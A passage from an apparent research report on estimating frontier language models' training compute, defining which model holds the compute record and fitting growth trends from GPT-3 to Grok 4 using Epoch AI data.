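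The results also depend heavily on the scoring. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a rerun of the code by two researchers, reported that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper said that it didn't. This helped small models, which guessed wrongly more often, and inflated the estimates for large ones. The rerun also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The two researchers took this as evidence that the method is unreliable, and Li agreed that it couldn't yet estimate the size of closed models. The revised version of Li's paper avoids negative scores by not penalizing wrong answers.

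Li's test may also underestimate a model's size when the model has stored facts that it doesn't give in its answers. The test puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 892 billion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a drop Li attributes to newer versions refusing more questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it could think before answering. On Li's line, that gain is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size, though the model's parameters hadn't changed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study of 13 language models, separates facts that a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but can't readily recall, whereas Li's test counts both as wrong answers.

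Even an exact parameter count wouldn't be enough to calculate training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, factual recall follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, but 6ND uses the active number. It also uses the token count, which is unknown. Suppose GPT-5.5 does have 4.7 trillion parameters. If 3% of them are active and OpenAI trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training took 1.3e25 FLOP. If 10% are active and it trained on 60 trillion tokens, pre-training took 1.7e26 FLOP, 13 times as much. Including the uncertainty in the model's size widens the range to between 4e24 and 5e26 FLOP.

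### ByteDance's model of up to 10 trillion parameters

A model with a very large parameter count can take modest compute to train. Thompson lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens. That comes to 9.7e24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with a quarter as many parameters.

In August 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance was pre-training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and ByteDance didn't immediately comment. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, said the exact figure would become clear only at a later stage. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid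 reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) mentioned a size of 5 trillion parameters.

The Financial Times reported that pre-training typically takes three to six months, which supplies one input for a hardware estimate. Reuters gave no number of chips, so that has to be an assumption. With 30,000 chips as fast as the H100, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the totals are:

30,000 × 989e12 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds (three months) = 9e25 FLOP

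30,000 × 989e12 × 0.4 × 1.58e7 seconds (six months) = 1.9e26 FLOP

Both are well below the 5e26 that Epoch estimates for Grok 4, which has less than a third as many parameters. To match Grok 4, ByteDance would need about 80,000 such chips for six months or 160,000 for three. ByteDance may have used more chips than the calculation assumes, but anyone claiming a new record would have to show that it used at least that many.

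Counting operations leads to a similar conclusion. If 4.3% of the model's 10 trillion parameters were active, as in Marin's model, training on 36 trillion tokens would take 9e25 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 FLOP would take about 190 trillion tokens, nearly six times the number Thompson lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On these assumptions, ByteDance's model would not hold the compute record, even if it is the largest by parameters.

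### Confidence bands and how errors combine

The confidence labels in Epoch AI's database stand for 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the interval for about one estimate in ten. The intervals extend in each direction by a factor of roughly 3 for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones.

Epoch's confidence label reflects the least certain of three values: training compute, parameters and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore be labeled "speculative" because its dataset size is unknown. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative compute estimate, yet the interval in GPT-4's own entry is far narrower than the factor of 31 that the label allows. Where an entry has its own interval, it is better to use that than the label.

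An estimator can also build an interval from the separate inputs. Compute is the product of these inputs, so their errors add on a log scale. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on that scale, the width of the combined interval is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. In the ByteDance example, suppose the 90% intervals are a factor of 3 for the number of chips, 1.4 for the running time and 1.3 for utilization. The combined 90% interval is then a factor of about 3.2.

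| Input | Middle value | 90% factor | Logarithm of factor | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Running time | 4.2 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Combined** | **1.3e26 FLOP** | **3.3** | **0.51** | **0.26** |

The interval runs from 4e25 to 4.3e26 FLOP. Multiplying the three error factors would give 5.5 instead of 3.3, but that overstates the uncertainty unless all three errors go in the same direction, as they might if the numbers came from a single source who wanted to make the project look big.

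The largest error dominates the total. Learning the exact utilization would reduce the combined factor only from 3.3 to 3.2, while learning the exact number of chips would reduce it to 1.5. Refining the utilization figure therefore helps little while the number of chips is a guess.

Epoch's compute estimate for Gemini Ultra is 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. The same arithmetic gives about a 66% chance that Gemini Ultra took more compute, using GPT-4's interval and the full speculative band for Gemini Ultra. If the Gemini Ultra estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the chance rises to about 85%.

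## Defining the language model that holds the compute record

A language model sets the compute record if it took more training compute than every language model released before it. If C_j is the training compute of model j and t_j is its release date, model j sets a record when:

C_j > C_i for every language model i with t_i < t_j

The running maximum is the largest training compute total among all models released up to a given date. Suppose developers release four models in sequence, trained with 1e25, 4e25, 3e25 and 6e25 FLOP. The running maximum rises from 1e25 to 4e25, stays there when the third model is released, and then rises to 6e25. The third model never holds the record, although it used three times as much compute as the first.

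The terms "compute-state-of-the-art" and "compute-SOTA" don't appear to have a standard published definition. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) has the closest equivalent, calling a model "record-setting" if it took more compute than any previously released model. A record for language models needs a narrower rule, because this one covers every kind of machine learning. Poleg's monthly chart has the same scope, and in 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked about the most compute anyone would use to train any "AI experiment", in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*.

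### AlphaGo and the choice of domain

In 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that play the board game Go. They were the first models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, and Rahman and colleagues estimate that they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Language models still used much less compute. GPT and GPT-2 used less than 1e23 FLOP, and no language model reached that scale until Google published Meena, a chatbot, in 2020.

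If one record covers all AI models, Go programs hold it for about three years, which hides the growth of language models. The record for language models was still below 1e23 FLOP at the end of 2019, and five months later GPT-3 took more than 3e23 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues describe an analysis by Lyzhov (2021), who argued that growth had stalled because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

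Excluding the two Go programs also lengthens the list of record holders. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues count seven record-setting models with the programs and nine without them, because the programs used more compute than several later models that would otherwise have set records.

Sevilla and colleagues left the programs out of one version of their analysis, and Epoch AI did the same in 2024. Epoch considered them untypical of modern machine learning because they play games and because most of their training compute went into generating data through simulated games. Generating data would be a poor reason to exclude a model today, because language models also generate their own training data during reinforcement learning, which may already account for about half of Grok 4's compute. It is safer to limit the record to language models from the start than to decide which points to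 exclude after seeing the chart.

Language models have to be selected before models are ranked by training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* first selects models with "Language" among their domains and then finds those that were in the top five when they were published. Ranking all models first and then removing the Go programs would leave no new language record between the programs' release and 2020. GPT-2, for example, would not count as a record because it used less training compute than AlphaGo Zero.

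### Multimodal models and training stages

The compute record should include language models that also accept images or sound, because excluding them would leave out most of the recent leaders. *Compute-intensive models* labels both Grok 3 and GPT-4o as language, vision and multimodal models. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the two largest models in Rahman and colleagues' dataset, also accept more than text.

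However, the "language" label can be too broad. Rahman and colleagues' language category, for example, includes some models that predict protein sequences. A better test is whether the model can answer general written questions in text. This test includes GPT-4 but excludes a video generator that takes written prompts, regardless of how much compute its developer used.

The most practical stages to count for the record are pre-training, the training of any inherited base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because published totals are usually meant to include most of these, though they don't always do so. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields in its database, defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, although Epoch's estimation rules keep fine-tuning separate.

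### Release dates and models that stay in-house

Suppose one company finishes training a 4e26 FLOP model in March but releases it in September, while another finishes and releases a 3e26 FLOP model in June. If the previous record was 2e26 FLOP, both models set records when models are ordered by release date, but only the 4e26 model does when they are ordered by the date training ended.

Release dates are more practical because developers rarely say when training ended. However, Epoch AI records a "publication, announcement, or release date", so a model can enter the series before anyone outside the company can use it. Epoch uses the 15th when it knows only the month and July 1 when it knows only the year. A model released on March 2 could therefore get a later date than one released on March 10. Poleg groups models by month, which avoids this problem but hides any record that lasts less than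 a month.

A release-based record also misses the largest models if developers keep them in-house. In the imaginary ledger used earlier to compare counting rules, the released student can hold the record with a total of 1.6e26 FLOP, even though its private teacher used 3e26 FLOP.

Developers sometimes describe a model without releasing it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out what its database covers, requires reliable documentation of a model and evidence that it was trained. ByteDance's reported model with up to 10 trillion parameters wouldn't qualify for the record while it was still in pre-training. A finished model with a published technical report can reasonably count from the report's date, as long as its entry is marked "unreleased" so that readers interested only in available models can exclude it.

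### Variants, ties and revised estimates

If a company fine-tuned Grok 4 with another 1e24 FLOP, the new version's total would include Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP and come to 5.01e26 FLOP, 0.2% above the record. Without a rule for variants, every minor update to the record holder would set a new record.

One solution is to borrow the European Commission's cutoff for modified models. A variant would set a new record only if it added more than a third of the total compute of the version that last held the record. Because the comparison is always with that version, several small updates could eventually add up to a new record. When a developer releases several sizes of a model together, only the largest can set the record. Epoch AI similarly gives preference in its database to the version of a model that used the most compute.

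If two models are exactly tied, the earlier one keeps the record. Ties occur more often than one might expect because estimators round their figures and sometimes copy them from one model to another. For example, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 are tied at 1.0e25 FLOP in Epoch's database. If two models come out on the same day, the larger one takes the record.

Estimates for the two models should also come from the same source where possible. Recalculating Grok 4's total from its chip-hours at 40% utilization gives a tie with Epoch's revised figure for Grok 3, but Epoch's total of 5e26 for Grok 4 makes it the record holder. A developer's published total should take priority if it covers the right stages. Otherwise, Epoch's database is a sensible default.

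The database has a compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models. A model without a figure may still be large. When Rahman and colleagues published their dataset in 2024, they thought Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably among the largest models to date, but they had no compute estimate for either.

Later information can change past records. Less prominent models can take months to enter Epoch's database, and a late addition can remove the record from a model that seemed to have set it. Keeping two versions of the series is therefore useful. One uses today's best estimates throughout, which is better for studying what happened. The other keeps the estimates people had at the time, which is fairer for judging old forecasts. Both should give the date of the database copy they use.

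### Alternatives to the running maximum

Researchers have used several other rules to pick out the largest models.

| Rule | A model qualifies if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | It exceeds every earlier model | One overestimate can block many later models |
| Within 10% of the record | It has at least 90% of the previous record holder's compute | Most estimates have much larger errors |
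| Large-scale outlier | It is well above the average for its time | Adding small models to the data changes the result |
| Running top N | Fewer than N earlier models exceed it | Variants of one model can fill several places |
| Fixed threshold | It exceeds a set number of FLOP | The threshold soon stops picking out the leaders |

Of these rules, only the running maximum identifies a single leader, but it depends heavily on individual estimates. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate those trends. They think these models reflect expensive attempts to push the state of the art more than the general trend.

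Errors also make the running maximum too high on average, because a model is more likely to hold the record if someone has overestimated its compute. Suppose two models were trained with the same compute, and each estimate has an independent error with a 90% interval of a factor of 3. On average, measured on a log scale, the higher estimate will be about 46% too high. With five such models, the highest estimate will average more than twice the true figure.

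Lohn (2023) included models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute. This rule includes close competitors, but Epoch AI considers it more sensitive to outliers than a running top ten. It also depends on small differences in compute, even though the estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3.

In their main analysis, Sevilla and colleagues gave each model a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of its compute was above or below the average for models published within about two years. From 2016, a model counted as large-scale if its Z-score was at least 0.76, which would be the top 22% in a normal distribution. They first chose the large models by eye and then set the cutoff to match.

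The result depends on which small models are in the dataset. If researchers add a hundred small academic models, the average falls, and a middling model may become "large-scale" without any change in its own compute. The rule also counts models published later, so nobody can settle a model's status on the day it is released.

Epoch replaced this rule in 2024 with the running top ten, which it found less sensitive to outliers and small models. The two Go programs could take only two of the ten places. A top N also gives researchers more data. Epoch's analysis of training durations found 42 language models that had been in the top five at some point since 2020, whereas Sevilla and colleagues, who excluded the Go programs, found only 26 record-setting models of all kinds in seven decades.

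The choice of N affects which models count as "frontier". When Epoch AI narrowed its frontier group from the top ten to the top five, a model ranked seventh at release would have lost its frontier status even with the same compute estimate. The choice seems to matter less for trends. Epoch's 2024 growth estimate barely changed for any N from 5 to 20, though Epoch reported no result for N = 1, the running maximum.

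Model variants can distort a top-N list more than a running maximum. If ten fine-tuned versions of the same model are each credited with its compute, they can fill the whole top ten. A top-N list also works poorly for early years, since the first N models in any dataset qualify automatically.

Fixed thresholds are the easiest to apply because they require an estimate for only one model, but they soon cover many models. In 2017, only the two Go programs exceeded 1e23 FLOP, while in 2023 alone developers released more than 40 models above that threshold. Regulators can adjust their thresholds as training compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the EU AI Office can raise or lower the Act's threshold, which would make a series based on it inconsistent over time.

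A threshold is still useful for asking whether any model has reached a given amount of training compute, because one can answer that without knowing which model holds the record. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 1e26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027.

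### The probability that a model holds the record

When estimates are uncertain, the model with the highest estimate may not have used the most compute. The chance that one model used more compute than another depends on the ratio of their estimates and the width of their uncertainty intervals.

Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale. If the 90% interval extends by a factor of f in each direction, the standard deviation is:

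s = log10(f) / 1.645

For a factor of 3, s is 0.29. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the probability that model j took more compute than model i is:

P = Φ(log10(C_j / C_i) / √(s_j² + s_i²))

Here C_j and C_i are the estimates, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal distribution that lies below it. For Grok 4 at 5e26 and Grok 3 at the older figure of 4.64e26, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.032. The combined standard deviation is 0.41, so the estimates differ by 0.08 standard deviations, which gives a probability of 53%. Using Epoch's revised figure of 3.5e26 for Grok 3 raises the probability to 65%.

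For 90% confidence, the new model's estimate would need to be about 3.4 times the old one. A rival to Grok 4 would need an estimate of about 1.7e27 FLOP. If the record grew steadily at fivefold a year, it would increase by that ratio in about nine months. The next table gives the required ratio for other intervals, including those Epoch AI uses for its confidence labels.

| 90% intervals of the two estimates | Ratio needed for 75% | Ratio needed for 90% |
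|---|---|---|
| Both a factor of 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Both a factor of 3 ("confident") | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| One a factor of 3, the other 10 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Both a factor of 10 ("likely") | 3.8 | 13 |
| Both a factor of 31 ("speculative") | 7.3 | 44 |

Better evidence would greatly reduce the lead needed. If both developers published their parameter and token counts, estimates could realistically be accurate to within a factor of 1.5, and a 60% lead would be enough for 90% confidence. Passing a fixed threshold also takes a smaller margin than beating another uncertain estimate. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, it needs to be 2.4 times the threshold for 90% confidence.

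The formula compares only two models, but a record holder has to exceed all earlier ones. If three models have the same estimate and equally large, independent errors, each has only a one-in-three chance of being the largest. When several models have close estimates, the simplest method is a simulation. The estimator draws a random total for each model from its interval, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the new model has the largest total.

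Wide intervals can also include implausible values. The speculative interval for Gemini Ultra extends a factor of 31 either side of 5.0e25 FLOP, so its upper end is 1.6e27 FLOP. This is three times Grok 4's total and hardly plausible for a model announced in 2023. If the interval for Grok 3's revised estimate is a factor of 3, the formula gives an 81% chance that Grok 3 took more compute than Gemini Ultra. Narrowing Gemini Ultra's interval to a factor of 3 raises the chance to 98%. Estimators should therefore check whether the developer had enough chips to reach the top of the interval before relying on a standard label such as "speculative".

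### What Grok 3 and Grok 4 have in common

The 53% figure assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which is unlikely for two models from the same company. Epoch estimated Grok 4's chip-hours by scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3, so a mistake about xAI's cluster could make both totals too high or both too low. Such shared errors don't affect which total is larger.

Correlation measures how closely the two errors move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect match. If both estimates have the same standard deviation s and the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With intervals of a factor of 3, the results are:

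| Correlation | Grok 4 larger, older Grok 3 figure | Grok 4 larger, revised Grok 3 figure | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 65% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 70% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 80% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 64% | 95% | 1.3 |

Comparing Grok 4 with the revised figure for Grok 3 may greatly overstate Grok 4's lead. If Epoch calculated Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP from the older Grok 3 figure, the revision should lower both. Reducing Grok 4's figure by the same proportion would give about 3.8e26 FLOP and leave its lead at only 8%. An estimator has to check that both figures come from the same version of the calculation before applying a correlation.

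The order would be clearer if Grok 4 had started from Grok 3's trained parameters. Both totals would then include the same base model's compute, so any error in that figure would cancel out when the totals were compared. Grok 4 would have used more compute if its additional training took more than Grok 3's post-training. Suppose the shared base took 3e26 FLOP, Grok 3's post-training took 1e25, and Grok 4's additional training took 1e26. Grok 4 would be ahead by 9e25 FLOP, and the lead would be the same if the base had actually taken 1e26 or 9e26.

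Public evidence doesn't establish whether Grok 4 reused Grok 3's trained parameters. xAI's chief executive said that both were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, which could mean that they share trained parameters or only that xAI trained the same design again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date. If that is true and the two models have the same number of active parameters, Grok 4 took more pre-training compute than Grok 3 whether or not it reused Grok 3's parameters. But if the claim about data came from an estimate of Grok 4's total compute, it isn't independent evidence that Grok 4 took more compute.

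The rule on variants would also apply if Grok 4 reused Grok 3's base. If Grok 4's total were then only 8% higher, it would count as an update and Grok 3 would keep the record. With totals of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 3.5e26 FLOP for Grok 3, the increase is 43%, which is enough for a new record. Under a rule that counted only pre-training, the two models would tie if xAI had added only reinforcement learning to the shared base. The evidence provisionally favors Grok 4 as the record holder.

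### A working definition

A language model sets the compute record on its release date if it took more compute to train than any language model released earlier. Multimodal models count if they can answer general questions in text. Training compute covers pre-training, any inherited base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The release date is the day the model first became available or the day its developer published a report on the finished model, whichever came first. To set a record, a variant must add more than a third of the previous record holder's compute. A tie does not change the record. Estimates come from one dated copy of a database, except where a developer has published a comparable total.

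| Label | Probability that the model exceeds all earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Confirmed record | At least 90% |
| Probable record | At least 75% but below 90% |
| Provisional record | Below 75%, but the model has the highest estimate |

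## Building the time series and fitting its growth

Under the working definition, nine language models have held the compute record, from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The dates and totals below come from Epoch AI's table of notable models as of November 17, 2026. The last column gives each total's 90% interval, and "assumed" marks a guess that the total is right to within a factor of 3.

| Model | Release date | FLOP | Multiple of previous record | Evidence | 90% interval |
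|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 3.1e23 | 2.8 | OpenAI's own total | Factor of 3 or better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 11, 2021 | 3.7e23 | 1.2 | Epoch's total | Factor of 3, assumed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | October 11, 2021 | 8.6e23 | 2.3 | Epoch's total, known parameter count | Factor of 3, assumed |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 23, 2021 | 1.0e24 | 1.2 | Epoch's total | Factor of 3, assumed |
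| PaLM 540B | April 4, 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 | Epoch's total, known parameter count | Factor of 3, assumed |
| GPT-4 | March 15, 2023 | 2.1e25 | 8.4 | Press reports on chips and running time | 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 6, 2023 | 5.0e25 | 2.4 | Benchmark scores and guesses about hardware | Factor of 31 |
| Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 3.5e26 | 7.0 | Chips, running time and xAI's comparisons | Factor of 3 |
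| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 5.0e26 | 1.4 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | Factor of 3, assumed |

Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, each beat the previous record by less than 20%. The compute estimates for each model and the previous record holder could be off by up to a factor of 3, so each model has only a 56–57% chance of having used more compute. Both records are therefore provisional.

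### Models that nearly made the list

The list above leaves out FLAN 137B, which Google released five weeks before Megatron-Turing, because its compute figure in Epoch's table, 2.0e24 FLOP, may be too high. If the figure is correct, two of the nine models on the list, Megatron-Turing and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, never held the record. For a model with 137 billion parameters, 6ND implies 2.4 trillion training tokens, eight times as many as GPT-3. The same calculation gives 270 billion tokens for Megatron-Turing and 770 billion for PaLM. The table lists LaMDA, a closely related Google model, at only 3.6e23 FLOP. The FLAN figure may count all the tokens in the dataset instead of those the model processed.

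The rule on variants excludes Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematics and science. Its 2.7e24 FLOP is only 8% above PaLM's total. Minerva still keeps GPT-3.5 off the list, because a record must exceed every earlier model and GPT-3.5's 2.6e24 FLOP exceeded PaLM's total but not Minerva's. The rule also excludes GPT-4 Turbo as an update to GPT-4. If OpenAI trained it from scratch, it held the record for the 30 days before Google announced Gemini Ultra, but its estimated 2.2e25 FLOP comes from benchmark scores and is only 5% above GPT-4's total.

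OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3. Epoch's table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, more than three times another Epoch estimate of 6.4e25. Even the higher figure is 40% below Grok 3's. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 two weeks earlier, it would have held the record for a few days.

No model in the table used more training compute than Grok 4. The table's newest entry dates from September 2025, but Epoch AI still ranked Grok 4 first a year later.

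### Fitting a straight line

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises along a straight line:

log10(C) = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, a is the height of the line at the starting date, and b is the slope in orders of magnitude per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.6 / b. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year, the slope is 0.70 and the doubling time is 5.2 months.

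The quickest estimate uses only the first and last models:

1. Grok 4's total divided by GPT-3's is 5.0e26 / 3.1e23, or about 1,610.
2. The base-10 logarithm of 1,610 is 3.21.
3. The two releases are 5.12 years apart, so the slope is 3.21 / 5.12 = 0.627.
4. The yearly factor is 10^0.627, or 4.2, and the doubling time is 5.8 months.

Rounding GPT-3's total to 3e23 raises the yearly factor to 4.3.

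A regression also uses the models in between. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. For the nine record holders, it gives growth of 5.2 times a year, noticeably faster than the two-point estimate. The two-point estimate is lower mostly because it starts at GPT-3, whose compute is 2.6 times the fitted value. It also ends at Grok 4, which is about 12% below the line.

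| Models used | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Grok 4 only | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| All nine record holders | 5.2 | 5.0 months |
| All except GPT-3 | 6.1 | 4.6 months |
| All except Jurassic-1-Jumbo and ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 4.7 | 5.3 months |
| With FLAN replacing Megatron-Turing and ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 4.8 | 5.3 months |

These differences grow quickly in a forecast. Over three years, 4.2-fold growth multiplies compute by 74 and 6.1-fold growth by 227.

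### Why record holders make a poor sample

Nine points are too few to estimate the growth rate precisely, as the table shows. Dropping GPT-3 alone raises the estimate from 5.2 to 6.1. The regression's usual 90% interval for all nine models is 4.2 to 6.5, which is too narrow because the formula treats the points as independent.

Record holders aren't independent. Each has to exceed the one before, so a series of records will fit an upward line fairly well whatever the rest of the field is doing. The nine-model line explains 96% of the variation in log compute, but this is weak evidence of steady growth. An error in one total also changes which other models appear, as with FLAN, and some totals, such as those for Grok 3 and Grok 4, share errors.

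Estimates for record holders tend to be too high. The size of this bias probably varies over time, because the evidence for GPT-3 is much better than the evidence for the models since 2023. The bias may therefore change the slope of the fitted line, whereas a constant bias would only raise the whole line.

Fitting only the record holders also discards good data. Llama 3.1 405B never held the record, so the fit omits it even though Meta published its total, 3.8e25 FLOP. The fit does include Gemini Ultra, whose total could be wrong by a factor of 31. A better way to measure growth is to fit a larger group of leading models and use the record holders only to identify who was ahead.

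### Growth estimates since 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The series runs from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, which used 300,000 times as much compute. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the trend is based on 15 systems. OpenAI's staff used their judgment to select well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it.

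OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3, but some required bold assumptions. For Google's neural translation system, OpenAI multiplied the compute of a research run by 32. The production system used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so the multiplier should be between 10 and 100, and 32 is the geometric mean of that range.

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend would have produced more than ten doublings.

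Sevilla and colleagues then separated large-scale models from the rest. Training compute for the 16 large-scale models from September 2015 to early 2022 doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. In a second fit, to 19 models from 2016 to 2022, it doubled every 10.7 months (interval 7.9 to 25.6). Compute for the other models doubled every 5.7 months, so on these figures compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for the rest. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

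In 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as before and switched to fitting growth to the running top ten models. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with evidence of a slowdown to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The training compute of the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Epoch AI's current figure for top-five language models since 2020, updated in November 2026, is also fivefold a year.

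| Study | Models | Period | Yearly factor (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 prominent models of all kinds | 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 16 large-scale models of all kinds | 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Top ten of all kinds | 2010–2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Top ten of all kinds, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
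| Epoch AI (2024) | Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 5.2 months |

Epoch also says the training compute trend among top-five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas the record rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The figures are compatible because the trend starts lower. In February 2020, Microsoft's Turing-NLG was among the five largest language models with 1.6e22 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-3's total three months later.

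### How AlphaGo and other choices change the result

AlphaGo Zero comes near the end of OpenAI's series, where a very high point makes the fitted line steeper. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, the two AlphaGo programs come early in the large-scale period, where high points make the line flatter. Part of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 9.9 months therefore comes from where each series starts and stops.

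Epoch fitted its top-ten data with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It tried a straight line, a line that bends at one date, and two lines with a jump between them. The table gives yearly growth, measured after the bend or jump if there is one.

| Shape of the trend | With AlphaGo | Without AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Line with a bend | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Two lines with a jump | 4.4 | 4.8 |

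Including the two AlphaGo programs barely changes a single line fitted to 14 years of data. It matters much more when the fit allows the trend to bend, because the two programs come just before the break and raise the starting point of the later line. Epoch preferred the 4.2 figure but said it was sensitive to these choices.

Epoch's newer table cuts the AlphaGo totals from above 1e23 FLOP to 3.4e20 for Master and 6.5e20 for Zero, less than a hundredth of the earlier figures. If the new figures are right, neither program was an outlier, and Google's translation system had used more compute than either, at 6.6e21 FLOP in September 2016. Compute still doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to that system. OpenAI's trend would then have held up to 2016 but ended by 2017, before OpenAI published it.

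The estimated growth rate for language models also depends on the shape of the trend. Epoch compared fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The bent line scored 136.3 and gave fivefold annual growth after mid-2020, while the version with a jump scored 135.7 and gave 6.7-fold annual growth. These scores are too close to favor either fit, so growth of 6 or 7 times a year is possible on the data up to 2024.

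### Language models catching up

Epoch's single-line fit to the training compute of the ten largest language models rose tenfold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, twice as fast as the later trend. Language models started that period far behind the largest models in other fields. GPT-1 used 1.8e19 FLOP in June 2018, and GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much two years later. Developers could scale language models up by matching the compute already used in other fields until around 2020, when language models became the largest models of any kind. Further growth then required larger clusters and budgets than anyone had used before.

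The starting date exaggerates the catch-up somewhat. Epoch started its series in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, because it had little earlier data on language models. That leaves out Google's translation system from nine months earlier. No model in Epoch's language category exceeded that system's training compute until RoBERTa in July 2019. The translation system couldn't answer general questions, so it doesn't belong in the record as defined here, but a chart of every model in the language category would show a much slower rise if it began in 2016.

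Epoch suggests a similar explanation for the slowdown across all models around 2018. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could grow them quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch isn't confident in this account.

Growth since 2020 is the most relevant for forecasting the language-model record because it excludes most of the catch-up. Epoch's interval of four- to sixfold also contains both the two-point estimate and the nine-model fit.

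### Testing the trend on later models

Epoch checked its growth rates by projecting GPT-3's training compute forward at fourfold and fivefold growth and comparing the results with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The last two rows below extend the test to models released after Epoch's data ended in May 2024.

| Model | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1e25 | 3e25 | 2.1e25 |
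| Gemini Ultra | 4e25 | 8e25 | 5.0e25 |
| Grok 3 | 2.2e26 | 6.2e26 | 3.5e26 |
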